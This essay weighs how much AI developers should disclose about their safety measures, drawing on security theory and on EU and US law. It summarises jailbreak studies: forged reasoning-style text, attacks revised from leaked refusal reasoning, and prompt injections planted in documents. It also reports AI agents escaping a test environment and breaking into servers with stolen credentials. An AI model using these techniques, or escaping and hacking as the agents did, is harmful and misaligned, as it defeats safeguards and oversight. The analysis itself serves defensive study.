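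A company can follow this advice without publishing anything, by hiring red-teamers and showing them everything in confidence. But outsiders would then have to trust that the private tests were thorough, and the 12 defences give them reason for doubt. The developers of those defences had also tested them and mostly reported excellent results. Other people, usually working from published descriptions, then showed how little those results meant. Secrecy did not obviously help Google's Model Armor, the only proprietary product among the 12. An automated attack that received the detector's verdicts and confidence scores beat it more than 90% of the time.

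These results don't rebut the argument that withholding information makes attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers had large amounts of computing power and tested whether each defence could be defeated, not how much effort it took. In a 1975 paper on computer security, reproduced in part in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended open designs, partly because nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. They acknowledged in a footnote that people used to military security disagreed, because a secret design might greatly increase the difficulties of breaking in, "especially the risk of detection". An AI developer that bans suspicious accounts also relies on the risk of detection to make attacks harder.

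### The price of opacity

Secrecy also has a cost for honest people, who can't adjust to a rule they don't know. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied this cost with the example of a bank that approves or refuses loans. Applicants change what they can about themselves in order to get approval. The bank expects this and sets its rule a little higher, so that the rule gives the right answers after people have adjusted. If the bank then hides the rule, applicants have to guess it from what happened to others, and they may adjust in the wrong way. Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as

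err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where f is the bank's rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess at it. The first term is the share of people the bank misjudges when they adjust to their guess, and the second is the share it misjudges when they adjust to the real rule. If the difference is positive, hiding the rule has made the bank's decisions worse.

Suppose an AI developer receives 100 requests for help with testing software for weaknesses. For each request, it counts the pieces of evidence that the work is authorised, such as a named client or a signed agreement. Sixty requests are honest and start with at least three pieces. Forty come from attackers, of which 20 start with two pieces and 20 with none. Anyone can add up to two more with reasonable effort. The developer requires five pieces, so every honest requester can qualify, while attackers can reach at most four.

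If the developer publishes the bar, it makes no mistakes. Now suppose it hides the bar, and a quarter of the people in each group believe that four pieces are enough. Forty of the honest requesters started with three or four pieces and needed to add something, and ten of them stop at four. One is a security engineer who has a signed agreement in her files and would have attached it if she had known she needed to. The developer refuses all ten, so hiding the bar raises its error rate from 0 to 10% without keeping out any attacker who would otherwise have got in.

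Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in this model, hiding the rule can change a person's result only from acceptance to refusal. Hiding it can therefore improve accuracy only by refusing people whom the public rule would have accepted by mistake. If the share of people whose result changes is more than twice the public rule's error rate, hiding the rule must reduce accuracy, because the new mistakes outnumber any corrections.

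The paper also reports simulations on about 20,000 loan records from the lending site Prosper. When each simulated applicant had seen only a few other people's results, hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. When each had seen 4,096 results, hiding it still lowered accuracy by about four points. In the worst cases, the hidden rule rejected about half of the qualified applicants whom the public rule would have approved. Applicants with few connections did badly because they had little to learn from. If the same holds for AI models, hiding a model's values may leave a researcher working alone worse off than attackers who share what they learn.

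The argument assumes that attackers won't go to more trouble than honest people, which is often false for AI. Suppose attackers in the example are willing to forge documents and can add three pieces of evidence instead of two. A public bar of five now lets in the 20 attackers who started with two. If the developer hides the bar and a quarter of people again aim too low, it lets in 15 attackers and refuses ten honest people. Errors rise from 20 to 25, so hiding the bar is still worse under the formula, which counts every error equally. But hiding it keeps out five attackers while refusing ten honest people, which is worthwhile if letting in one attacker is more than twice as bad as refusing one honest person. Nearly everyone would accept that tradeoff for biological weapons, but many people wouldn't for routine questions about software security.

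Hiding the bar can also reduce errors, as Ghalme and colleagues point out. If the developer had naively set the bar at three, publishing it would have let in attackers who started with two pieces. Hiding it would have kept out those who aimed too low, without refusing any honest requests.

The harm caused by secrecy is a good reason to publish some enforcement details but a poor reason to publish others. Publishing a rule helps honest people more than attackers if it requires something honest people can supply more easily, such as confirmation from an employer. But if the rule depends on how a request is worded, attackers can copy the approved wording as easily as honest people can.

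### What people are owed

There is also a moral argument for publishing rules, whether or not publication improves security. A developer that holds people to a rule owes them a statement of it. Under its rules, a developer can refuse users' requests or close their accounts, and some users need those accounts for their work. People can't deliberately follow a rule they have no way of knowing, and they can't object to it or show that somebody has misapplied it.

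Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, made a related argument about the American government's secrecy over its anti-terrorism measures. He granted that secrecy keeps terrorists, especially the less competent ones, from learning about the measures. But it also prevents citizens, to whom the government is accountable, from judging whether the measures work. Supporters of withholding can object that an AI company isn't a government and that dissatisfied customers can leave. But leaving may not be an option for someone whose employer chose the product, and it helps little if the alternatives are other closed models with equally private thresholds. Hall and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act already includes some elements of a right to know about automated decisions that affect people.

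The better reply is that a developer owes people its rules but not its means of catching those who break them, just as a tax authority owes people the tax code but not its audit formula. The developer also has obligations to people who might be harmed by a weapon or a cyberattack, and they never agreed to bear extra risk so that somebody else could have a fuller explanation. On this view, the developer should publish the values document and keep the thresholds secret, which is roughly what the leading closed developers do.

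It works less well when a classifier blocks more than the published policy forbids, as Anthropic acknowledges its own sometimes do. A student who asks an innocent question about growing yeast has broken no published rule, so if the classifier blocks her, she is being held to a hidden one. She has little use for the threshold itself, but she needs to know that the classifier makes such mistakes and to have someone to complain to who can correct them. A developer can provide both without telling an attacker much.

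### Values that work only in secret

Advocates of publishing can also argue that a value that works only while it is secret was never robust. Suppose a model refuses to help poison somebody because it recognises the harm. An attacker who reads about this in a values document still has to disguise the request. Now suppose the model gives the same help to anyone who claims to be a nurse. An attacker who reads that rule can exploit it, but so can one who guesses it. The fault is that the model trusts a claim anyone can make, and hiding the rule leaves that fault in place until somebody finds it. On this view, any damage from publishing such a value is a reason to fix the value.

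But some good values are easy to exploit. A doctor who believes her patients when they describe their pain will sometimes prescribe to a liar, and a liar who knows which symptoms persuade her will succeed more often. We wouldn't call her trust a defect or ask her to publish a list of those symptoms. If a model had to withstand every well-informed liar, it could hardly trust anyone, and it would have to turn away real nurses with urgent questions about overdoses. Some secrecy may let a model be more generous than it otherwise could be.

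This is a strong reply, but it justifies hiding only the list of persuasive symptoms. Everyone already knows that doctors generally believe their patients, and this does no harm. A sensible doctor also wouldn't hand over something that could kill thousands of people because of a good story. A developer can likewise say publicly that its model gives people the benefit of the doubt on ordinary requests and gives unverified claims less weight as the possible harm grows. If the model really behaves that way, a liar who has read the statement still can't talk it into helping with a weapon.

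## The case for telling different audiences different amounts

Some people think the debate over whether AI developers should publish or withhold information overlooks the option of sharing it with only some people. They want a developer to publish its values document, restrict enforcement details such as classifier thresholds, and give independent evaluators and regulators much fuller access. Similarly, a doctor who doesn't tell patients which symptoms would persuade her to prescribe a drug can still show that list to an inspector who reviews her prescriptions.

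The argument for partial disclosure predates chatbots. In a 2004 debate about computer security, David Byrden called it "an unhelpful oversimplification" to assume that disclosure must cover every detail, because people who favour disclosure don't recommend disclosing everything (Farber, *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, 2004). California's legislators took a similar position in SB 53, their 2025 law on the largest AI models. They wrote in its findings that greater transparency can "advance accountability, competition, and public trust", but they also let developers redact parts of the documents they must publish, for reasons that include public safety (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

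The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives a reason to show regulators more than the public. Developers who sign its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), agree to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test of a model, "to facilitate independent interpretation of the model evaluation results". An official who saw only the developer's summary would have to trust the developer's interpretation.

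Different audiences also need different information. A user mostly needs to know what she may ask for, and a critic needs to know what the developer wants the model to value. Neither has much use for a classifier's threshold. An evaluator testing whether the classifier works may well need it, but there are few evaluators and the developer knows who they are. An attacker can read anything published, but would have to deceive, bribe or hack somebody to read what only evaluators receive.

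### Swire's model

The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose view of secrecy the Princeton post disputed, devised a model that helps decide which details to share with which audience. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) set out to determine when each of two conflicting slogans is right. People in computer security say that there is no security through obscurity, whereas the traditional military slogan, as Swire (2004) noted in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, is that "loose lips sink ships".

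Swire rates how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, each as high or low. If disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, the owner of a system should publish, as open-source programmers do. If it helps attackers a lot and defenders little, the owner should keep quiet, as navies do about ship movements. If it does little for either, the decision hardly matters. If it helps both a lot, the owner should share the information among defenders only. Police forces do this with lists of suspects, which officers need but which would also help the suspects. On the middle view, most enforcement detail belongs in this last category.

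In the model, secrecy also becomes less useful as attackers learn what is hidden. A hidden trapdoor may catch the first burglar, but if he escapes and tells his friends, it is unlikely to catch the next. The value of hiding a defence therefore depends on how often attackers try, how much they learn each time, how freely they share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence before the next attempt.

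Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 queries to estimate a classifier's threshold and sends 100 a day, so the threshold stays secret for ten days. Changing it every week would keep it secret from this attacker all year, but changing it once a year would keep it secret for less than 3% of the year. Ten attackers who share their results need only one day, so even weekly changes would keep the threshold secret for just one day in seven. These figures are optimistic for the developer because they assume that each change makes earlier results useless, when in practice a developer can move a threshold only within a limited range.

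The table below applies the model to four things a developer might disclose. "Defenders" here include honest users, businesses that build on the AI model, and outside researchers, but not the developer, who already has the information.

| | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | How often attackers can probe it | How easily the developer can change it | Audience the model suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
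| Values document | Low | High | In every conversation | With difficulty, since the model needs retraining | Everyone |
| Refusal category | Low to moderate | High for the user who was refused | At every refusal | Easily | The user concerned |
| Classifier threshold | High | Low for users, high for evaluators | With every query, though each reveals little | Easily, within limits | Evaluators and regulators |
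| Raw reasoning trace | Probably high | Moderate for users, high for evaluators | With every query if shown, rarely if hidden | With difficulty, since it depends on training | Evaluators and regulators, with a summary for users |

These rankings are judgements, clearest for the values document and least certain for the reasoning trace. If traces turned out to help attackers only a little, the model would support showing them to everyone.

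Swire's model also suggests that secrecy is more useful for some enforcement details than for others. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlighted his remark that secrecy greatly helps surveillance. Someone talking in a bugged room gets no feedback that would reveal where the microphone is. When a classifier blocks requests, an attacker learns from every attempt whether it got through. A monitor that silently flags an account for human review is much more like the microphone, at least until the developer closes the account. A developer that could keep only one of these secret would probably do better to hide the monitoring signals and publish the blocking threshold.

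The comparison with open-source software is weaker in one respect, because anyone who finds a fault in such software can write a fix, while only the developer can change a closed AI model. Outsiders who learn about a weakness in a closed model can report it, but that helps only if the developer acts. This makes it more reasonable to tell only a few evaluators whom the developer has agreed to listen to. But a small group will miss faults that a crowd would find, especially in languages or professions that none of its members knows.

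The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to Swire's model as soon as Swire circulated a draft, which concluded that computer and physical security don't necessarily differ. "Do you know if you got hacked today?" Aitel (2004) asked, pointing out that Swire would know if somebody had stolen his chair. The objection applies to AI developers too, because being able to change a threshold easily helps little if they don't know when attackers have found it. One answer is to change the threshold on a schedule, without waiting for evidence of a leak.

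### How many people can know

Restricted information becomes harder to protect as more people receive it. If each person who knows a threshold has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten people, 63% with a hundred and over 99% with five hundred. A developer could therefore expect its thresholds to stay secret for some time if it shared them with a small team of evaluators, but not if it gave them to every customer who had passed an identity check.

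A developer can still tell verified customers more than it tells the public. Once it has checked the security engineer's employer, it could tell her why it refused her request without telling her how the classifier would score anyone else's. If she leaks the explanation, attackers learn about only one request. But some attackers will pass the check, with forged papers or a real job at a real company, and they can collect many such explanations. The developer can limit the damage by watching for customers whose refused requests look like a search for what the classifier will let through.

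A developer should also be able to withstand a leak. If tests with informed red-teamers, of the kind Nasr and colleagues recommend, suggest that a leak would be catastrophic, telling ten people the threshold instead of five hundred only delays the harm. For open-weight models, the division between audiences largely disappears, because everyone who downloads one has the same access.

### What European law requires

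Neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish classifier thresholds or raw reasoning. They differ much more over what regulators receive.

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Their duties under the Act took effect on August 2, 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later, including by requesting information and access to models. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. The Code's safety chapter, according to the Commission, is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

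Under that chapter, a developer must send the AI Office a Model Report on each such model. The report must include the system prompt, the principles the model should follow, how it should rank different principles and instructions, and which topics it should refuse. A developer with a public values document can link to it for the principles. The report must also describe every safety measure and its limitations, and include information that bears on whether the measures work, for example if the model's chain of thought has become harder for people to read.

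The AI Office receives all this "without redactions, unless they are required by national security laws", so a developer cannot withhold a page from it as a trade secret. But a description of a classifier need not include its exact threshold, so an official who wanted that number might have to ask. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, though the AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver it up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report first. The regulator may therefore get the full details of a model's safeguards about three weeks after attackers have started testing them.

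The Code has two other audiences. Businesses that build on a model are entitled to documentation and any clarifications they need, normally within 14 days of asking. The public gets the least information. Developers must publish summaries of their safety policies and Model Reports when needed to assess or reduce serious risks, but they may leave out anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to justify each omission to the public, though the AI Office can compare the summary with the full report.

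### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, gives the public more information and regulators less. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which include an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The "thresholds" that the framework must cover are levels of capability at which a model might become dangerous, not the scores at which a classifier blocks a request. With each new model, developers must also publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing the risks. These duties don't include publishing a values document, so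 developers can choose whether to publish one.

A developer may redact these publications only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years, but it doesn't have to show that text to anyone. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risk that a developer's internal use of its models leads to a catastrophe. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and they don't reveal what was redacted from a published framework.

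The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as first passed, let developers redact the safety protocol they published but required them to show the state's attorney general and homeland security division, on request, a version with "redactions only to the extent required by federal law". The governor signed an amendment on March 27, 2026 that produced the final law, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same redaction rule as California's law and no longer gives regulators the right to see the fuller version.

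The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 it imposes no duties on developers. Once it takes effect, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, which might restore part of what the amendment removed. For now, the EU is the only one of the three that routinely gives a regulator the unredacted version, and neither American law is a full working example of the middle view.

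### Security or convenience

Swire (2006) argued in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* that an organisation deciding what to disclose makes two largely independent assessments, one of the effect on security and one of the effect on competition. A redaction can therefore protect the public, the company's profits, or both. Suppose a developer redacts the number of people who review flagged accounts at night. Attackers would like to know when nobody is watching, so there is a good security reason for the redaction. But if only one person reviews the accounts, the redaction also hides something that customers and journalists would want to know.

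American law lets developers redact text to protect either trade secrets or public safety. They must justify their redactions, which should at least tell readers which reason they are claiming. But readers who see only the words "public safety" beside a black bar can't check the claim. Checking it requires reading the unredacted page and judging whether it would help an attacker, and in California nobody outside the company routinely gets to do that.

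Fines alone are unlikely to keep developers honest. The final RAISE Act will cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. If a developer thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught making an unjustified redaction, its expected fine is at most $100,000, which is less than 0.02% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the Act's main duties. The 2025 version allowed fines ten times as high, but even those would have been small for such a company.

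The requirement to keep the unredacted text for five years may be a better deterrent. If an incident leads to a lawsuit, an investigator might obtain the text and compare it with the reason the developer gave for redacting it. A developer that had used "public safety" to cover up a known weakness would have to explain why its published justification was false. Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. But a convenient redaction that never contributes to an incident will probably stay hidden.

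An easier check would be to let an independent reviewer read a random sample of the redactions. If four of a framework's 40 redactions are unjustified, a reviewer who reads ten has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. The chance of missing all four is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30%. The reviewer would see only a quarter of the sensitive material and could publish the number of unjustified redactions without revealing the redacted text. This would work only if the company could neither choose the sample nor dismiss the reviewer for an embarrassing result.

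### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge private access. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August.

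OpenAI then dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it.

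OpenAI gave a different account. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. It hasn't disclosed what the violations were.

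In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to a news site concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor a new model. They asked OpenAI to keep its commitment to have outside safety evaluators work inside the company, and feared it might use the dismissals to justify giving auditors "much more limited access and scope". They didn't ask for everything to be public. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, which is consistent with believing that different audiences should be told different amounts.

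Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the evidence that would settle it is confidential. If Korbak's account is correct, an employee lost his job over how he spoke to the evaluator he was supposed to inform. His former colleagues would then have good reason to tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI never changed its written policy. If OpenAI's account is correct, people it trusted with restricted information mishandled that information. A company can hardly open its systems to evaluators if it can't rely on its own staff to follow its rules on what they may share.

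The middle view has a problem on either account, because OpenAI decides what an evaluator may see, interprets its own policy in a dispute, and can dismiss an employee who reads the policy differently. METR's report is evidence that private access can still produce something useful for the public. But OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, and a company can usually choose not to invite an evaluator again.

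The EU's Code partly solves this. Developers must send the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and must let the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. A developer that used no independent evaluator must explain why it didn't need one. Under the Code, signatories also must not retaliate against people who give "competent authorities" information about serious risks that they reasonably believe is true. A nonprofit such as METR is not a competent authority, so this protection may not cover an employee who told an evaluator more than a manager wanted. A written agreement between developer and evaluator, listing what staff may share and who settles disputes, would protect both the employee and the secrets better than an informal understanding.

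### Access that a company can't refuse

Regulators can sometimes obtain information that a company hasn't offered. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026).

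On October 26, the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other, unnamed AI companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic had warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

These demands are good evidence that a developer's decision to keep something private isn't final, even where no AI law gives a regulator the unredacted text. The FTC can use its general powers over unfair or deceptive business practices, which apply however a company redacts its safety framework. It can also ask people about things a document doesn't cover, such as who knew about a weakness and when.

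But the FTC began its investigation only in the summer of 2026, amid a series of safety incidents. An inquiry that starts after the harm is a poor substitute for an official who reads every report when a model goes on sale. Federal law generally keeps the documents confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case. Companies may also worry that the government has political motives. Anthropic told prospective investors that it expected to remain subject to disproportionate government scrutiny. A developer that fears a hostile regulator has a reason to write less down, which would also leave evaluators with less to read.

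The request for marketing materials matters because an agency that investigates deception compares what a company told its customers with what it did. A public values document therefore gives investigators promises to test. Some people also want developers to report regularly on how well their models follow these documents. But a developer that publishes detailed promises gives investigators more chances to find a broken one than a developer that publishes almost nothing. As long as publishing a values document is voluntary, a cautious company lawyer might recommend a shorter one.

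## Does visible reasoning make jailbreaks succeed more often?

Measuring how much visible reasoning helps attackers requires running the same attack on the same model twice, once with the reasoning shown and once with it hidden. Studies of reasoning models more often compare a new attack with an older one, or with no attack. *AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ran the direct test on two models from the first half of 2025 and found that hiding the reasoning cut the success rate by between two and six percentage points. Other studies report much larger numbers, but most of them measure how well an attack works, and only indirectly what the attacker gained from reading the reasoning.

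### Imitating a model's reasoning

*H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, February 2025) reported an attack that broke every reasoning model tested. The test set had 50 requests in ten categories, including terrorism, cybercrime and self-harm. In each one, a supposed teacher asked for criminal methods to use in a training course. OpenAI's published policy allowed general, neutral discussion of harmful subjects for education, so the requests tested how far models would extend that allowance. Without the attack, OpenAI's o1 refused about 99% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 about 20%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking less than 10%. The rate for o1 is high partly because Kuo and colleagues used o1's refusals to decide which requests were dangerous enough to include.

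They then added text that imitated a model's own reasoning.

| Target | Success without the attack | Success with the attack | Whose reasoning the attackers imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% | o1's, as ChatGPT displayed it |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% | o1's |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 98.0% | o1's, because the o3-mini API displayed none |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | 96.8% | Its own, with help from o1's on two requests |
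| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6% | 100% | Its own, with help from o1's on two requests |

Imitating a model's reasoning was clearly a strong attack, and in some cases refusals fell below 2%. The results for OpenAI's models matter most, because DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini rarely resisted to begin with. Two older jailbreaks that didn't use reasoning succeeded against o1 only 1% and 32% of the time.

It is less clear that the attackers needed to see the target's reasoning. Kuo and colleagues didn't test imitations written by someone who had never read o1's reasoning, and they wrote theirs carefully for each request, which the older methods don't require. Reasoning borrowed from o1 worked on o3-mini 98% of the time, which suggests that the target's own reasoning wasn't essential. The attack succeeded more often on o3-mini than on o1 and produced more harmful answers on average, although Kuo and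 colleagues describe it as relatively less effective on o3-mini and suggest that the borrowed reasoning was to blame.

ChatGPT displayed only summaries of o1's reasoning, as the leading closed developers still do, and they were enough for this attack.

### Form and content

Displayed reasoning can reveal how a model decides whether its policy allows a request and how it works out the answer. Kuo and colleagues first took o1's statements that a request broke the rules, changed them to say that it complied, and gave them back to the model, which still refused. The attack succeeded only when they left policy out and imitated the way o1 wrote when it was already working on an answer.

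The attackers gained from the form of o1's working, which they had collected from milder questions it was willing to answer, and gained nothing from its account of its values. For a developer deciding what to disclose, this matters more than the success rates. Encrypting only the dangerous parts of a trace, as Anthropic once did, would have left that kind of material visible. Kuo and colleagues' first recommendation is nevertheless to hide the safety reasoning, although this was the part they couldn't use on o1.

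However, they offer little evidence for this. They give no success rate for the failed version, and they reused whole traces, including the policy reasoning, on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini without trouble.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, separated form from content much more carefully. A language model receives everything as one stream of text, including the user's message, any web pages it opens and its own earlier reasoning, with special markers labeling each part. Ye and colleagues found that models rely heavily on how a passage sounds to judge where it came from, so a model can trust a user's text as it would its own conclusions if the text sounds like its reasoning.

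The test covered six OpenAI models and the 313 forbidden requests in StrongREJECT. Each attack was a single message containing forged reasoning, with no retries. The models gave harmful answers to between 0 and 4% of requests without the forged reasoning, and to about 60% on average with it. That rate was above 80% for o4-mini and OpenAI's two open-weight models, and between 17% and 52% for the three models in the GPT-5 family.

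Ye and colleagues then had another model rewrite the forged reasoning in ordinary prose. The argument stayed the same, but the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They also kept the original style and replaced the argument with nonsense, such as a claim that the request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt. Absurd arguments succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. An attacker who studied a values document to write a more convincing argument would apparently have gained very little in this kind of attack.

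Measurements of the models' internal activity support the same explanation. The researchers trained a simple classifier to estimate from this activity how strongly a model treated a passage as its own reasoning. Forged passages with the lowest scores succeeded 9% of the time, and those with the highest succeeded 90% of the time.

False claims about policy worked in the forgeries of Ye and colleagues but failed on o1 in the study by Kuo and colleagues. The two studies used different models, which may fully explain the conflict. The claims may also have failed on o1 because Kuo and colleagues copied the style of its summaries, which probably sound less like o1's reasoning than the raw trace does. Neither study's attackers needed a true account of the model's rules.

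### Whose reasoning an attacker needs to see

Even if form is what matters, hiding a model's reasoning traces may not keep attackers from learning that form. Ye and colleagues found that several model families reason in a similar style, and they used one shared set of examples for most of their targets. For models that hide their raw reasoning, they collected examples that had leaked into visible answers. Attackers can also generate as many examples as they want with open-weight models.

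Imitating the target's own reasoning style can still help an attacker. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested this in November 2026 with AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The experiment tested prompt injection rather than the agents' willingness to answer forbidden questions. Each agent had to summarise a business document in which the attackers had planted instructions for one of two harmful tasks. The attackers wrote the instructions in the target's reasoning style, in another model's reasoning style, or in ordinary wording, and ran each version 50 times.

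Attacks on MiniMax-M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded in 42% of runs on one task and 50% on the other when they imitated the model's own reasoning. When they imitated the reasoning of GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, they succeeded in 20% and 14%. Attacks in ordinary wording never succeeded. An attacker who had seen MiniMax's reasoning therefore succeeded roughly two to three and a half times as often as one who had to imitate another model's.

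This is some of the best evidence for hiding traces, but it doesn't easily apply to closed chatbots. GLM-5.2 was far more resistant, and attacks in its own style succeeded in 16% of runs on one task and none on the other. Most of the successes on MiniMax also depended on markers that some models use to separate their reasoning from other text. Without them, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. An operator could prevent most of those successes by removing the markers from incoming documents, while leaving the model's reasoning visible. Illendula and colleagues warn against relying on this defense, because in a separate test one of the three models leaked data about as often without the markers as with them.

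### What refusals leak

An attacker can also use visible reasoning to find out why an attempt failed. Liang and colleagues automated this with a small model that had little safety training. It wrote attacks on larger models, with up to ten attempts per request. If the target refused and showed its reasoning, the small model revised the attack to address the concerns in that reasoning. The researchers reported success rates close to 100% and concluded that transparent reasoning "creates a critical and exploitable attack surface".

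The paper's results don't support so strong a conclusion. Nearly all the successes on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came on the first attempt. On two of the three sets of requests, for example, the first attempt on Gemini succeeded for 49 of 50. A first attempt can't exploit the reasoning in a refusal, because the target hasn't refused anything yet. On o4-mini, the first attempt succeeded for 38 of 50 AdvBench requests and 31 of 50 HarmBench requests. Leaked reasoning could explain only the later successes, 12 on AdvBench and 19 on HarmBench, and the attacker had used it in just 7 and 14 of those.

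Liang and colleagues then hid the reasoning and ran the attack again on the two models that had resisted best. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Target | Requests | Success, reasoning shown | Success, reasoning hidden | Queries per success, shown | Queries per success, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | AdvBench (50) | 100% | 96% | 1.70 | 1.86 |
| o4-mini | StrongREJECT (54) | 96.3% | 94.4% | 1.35 | 1.42 |
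| o4-mini | HarmBench (50) | 100% | 96% | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AdvBench (50) | 96% | 92% | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | StrongREJECT (54) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 1.56 | 1.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | HarmBench (50) | 92% | 86% | 1.76 | 1.98 |

In each row, one to three fewer attacks succeeded when the reasoning was hidden. Over all six rows, successes fell by 12, from 297 to 285 out of 308. The effect is small but probably real, since all six rates fell, which would happen only about one time in 64 if hiding the reasoning made no difference and the rows were independent. The attacker had used leaked reasoning in about 51 successes on these two models, so roughly three-quarters of those attacks would apparently have succeeded without it.

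In Liang and colleagues' study, attackers who couldn't see the reasoning needed between 5% and 15% more queries per success. But Kaneko and Baldwin found that visible reasoning cut the number of queries from about a thousand to a few dozen. The two results may be compatible. Liang and colleagues' attack needed fewer than two queries on average, so seeing the reasoning could save very few. It should help more against a model that takes hundreds of attempts to jailbreak.

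The attacker could probably see more of Claude's reasoning, which was mostly raw, than of o4-mini's, which OpenAI generally summarised. When Liang and colleagues hid the reasoning, the attacker had seven fewer successes against Claude and five fewer against o4-mini, but that difference is too small to mean much.

In another test in the same paper, hiding Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning reduced the success rate on AdvBench from 96% to 92%. A strict system prompt, written by people who knew how the attack worked, reduced it from 96% to 8%, but Claude also refused more harmless test questions, 22.1% instead of 9.6%. Hiding the reasoning is easier on users in that respect, but it did very little to stop this attack.

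### K2 Think

The content of K2 Think's reasoning probably did help attackers. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates built this open reasoning model with the technology company G42 and released it in September 2025. Anyone who clicked on an answer could read the whole reasoning behind it, according to SecurityWeek's *UAE’s K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features*. When the model refused a request, its reasoning sometimes named the rules it was applying.

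The security firm Adversa AI used a model's visible reasoning to map its rules. Its testers made a forbidden request, read which rule had led the model to refuse, and accounted for that rule in their next attempt. Adversa AI's *AI Reasoning Leakage Vulnerability* reports that the model went from refusing to complying fully in five or six tries. A general attempt to set the rules aside had failed, while one that addressed them specifically succeeded, so reading the reasoning probably helped.

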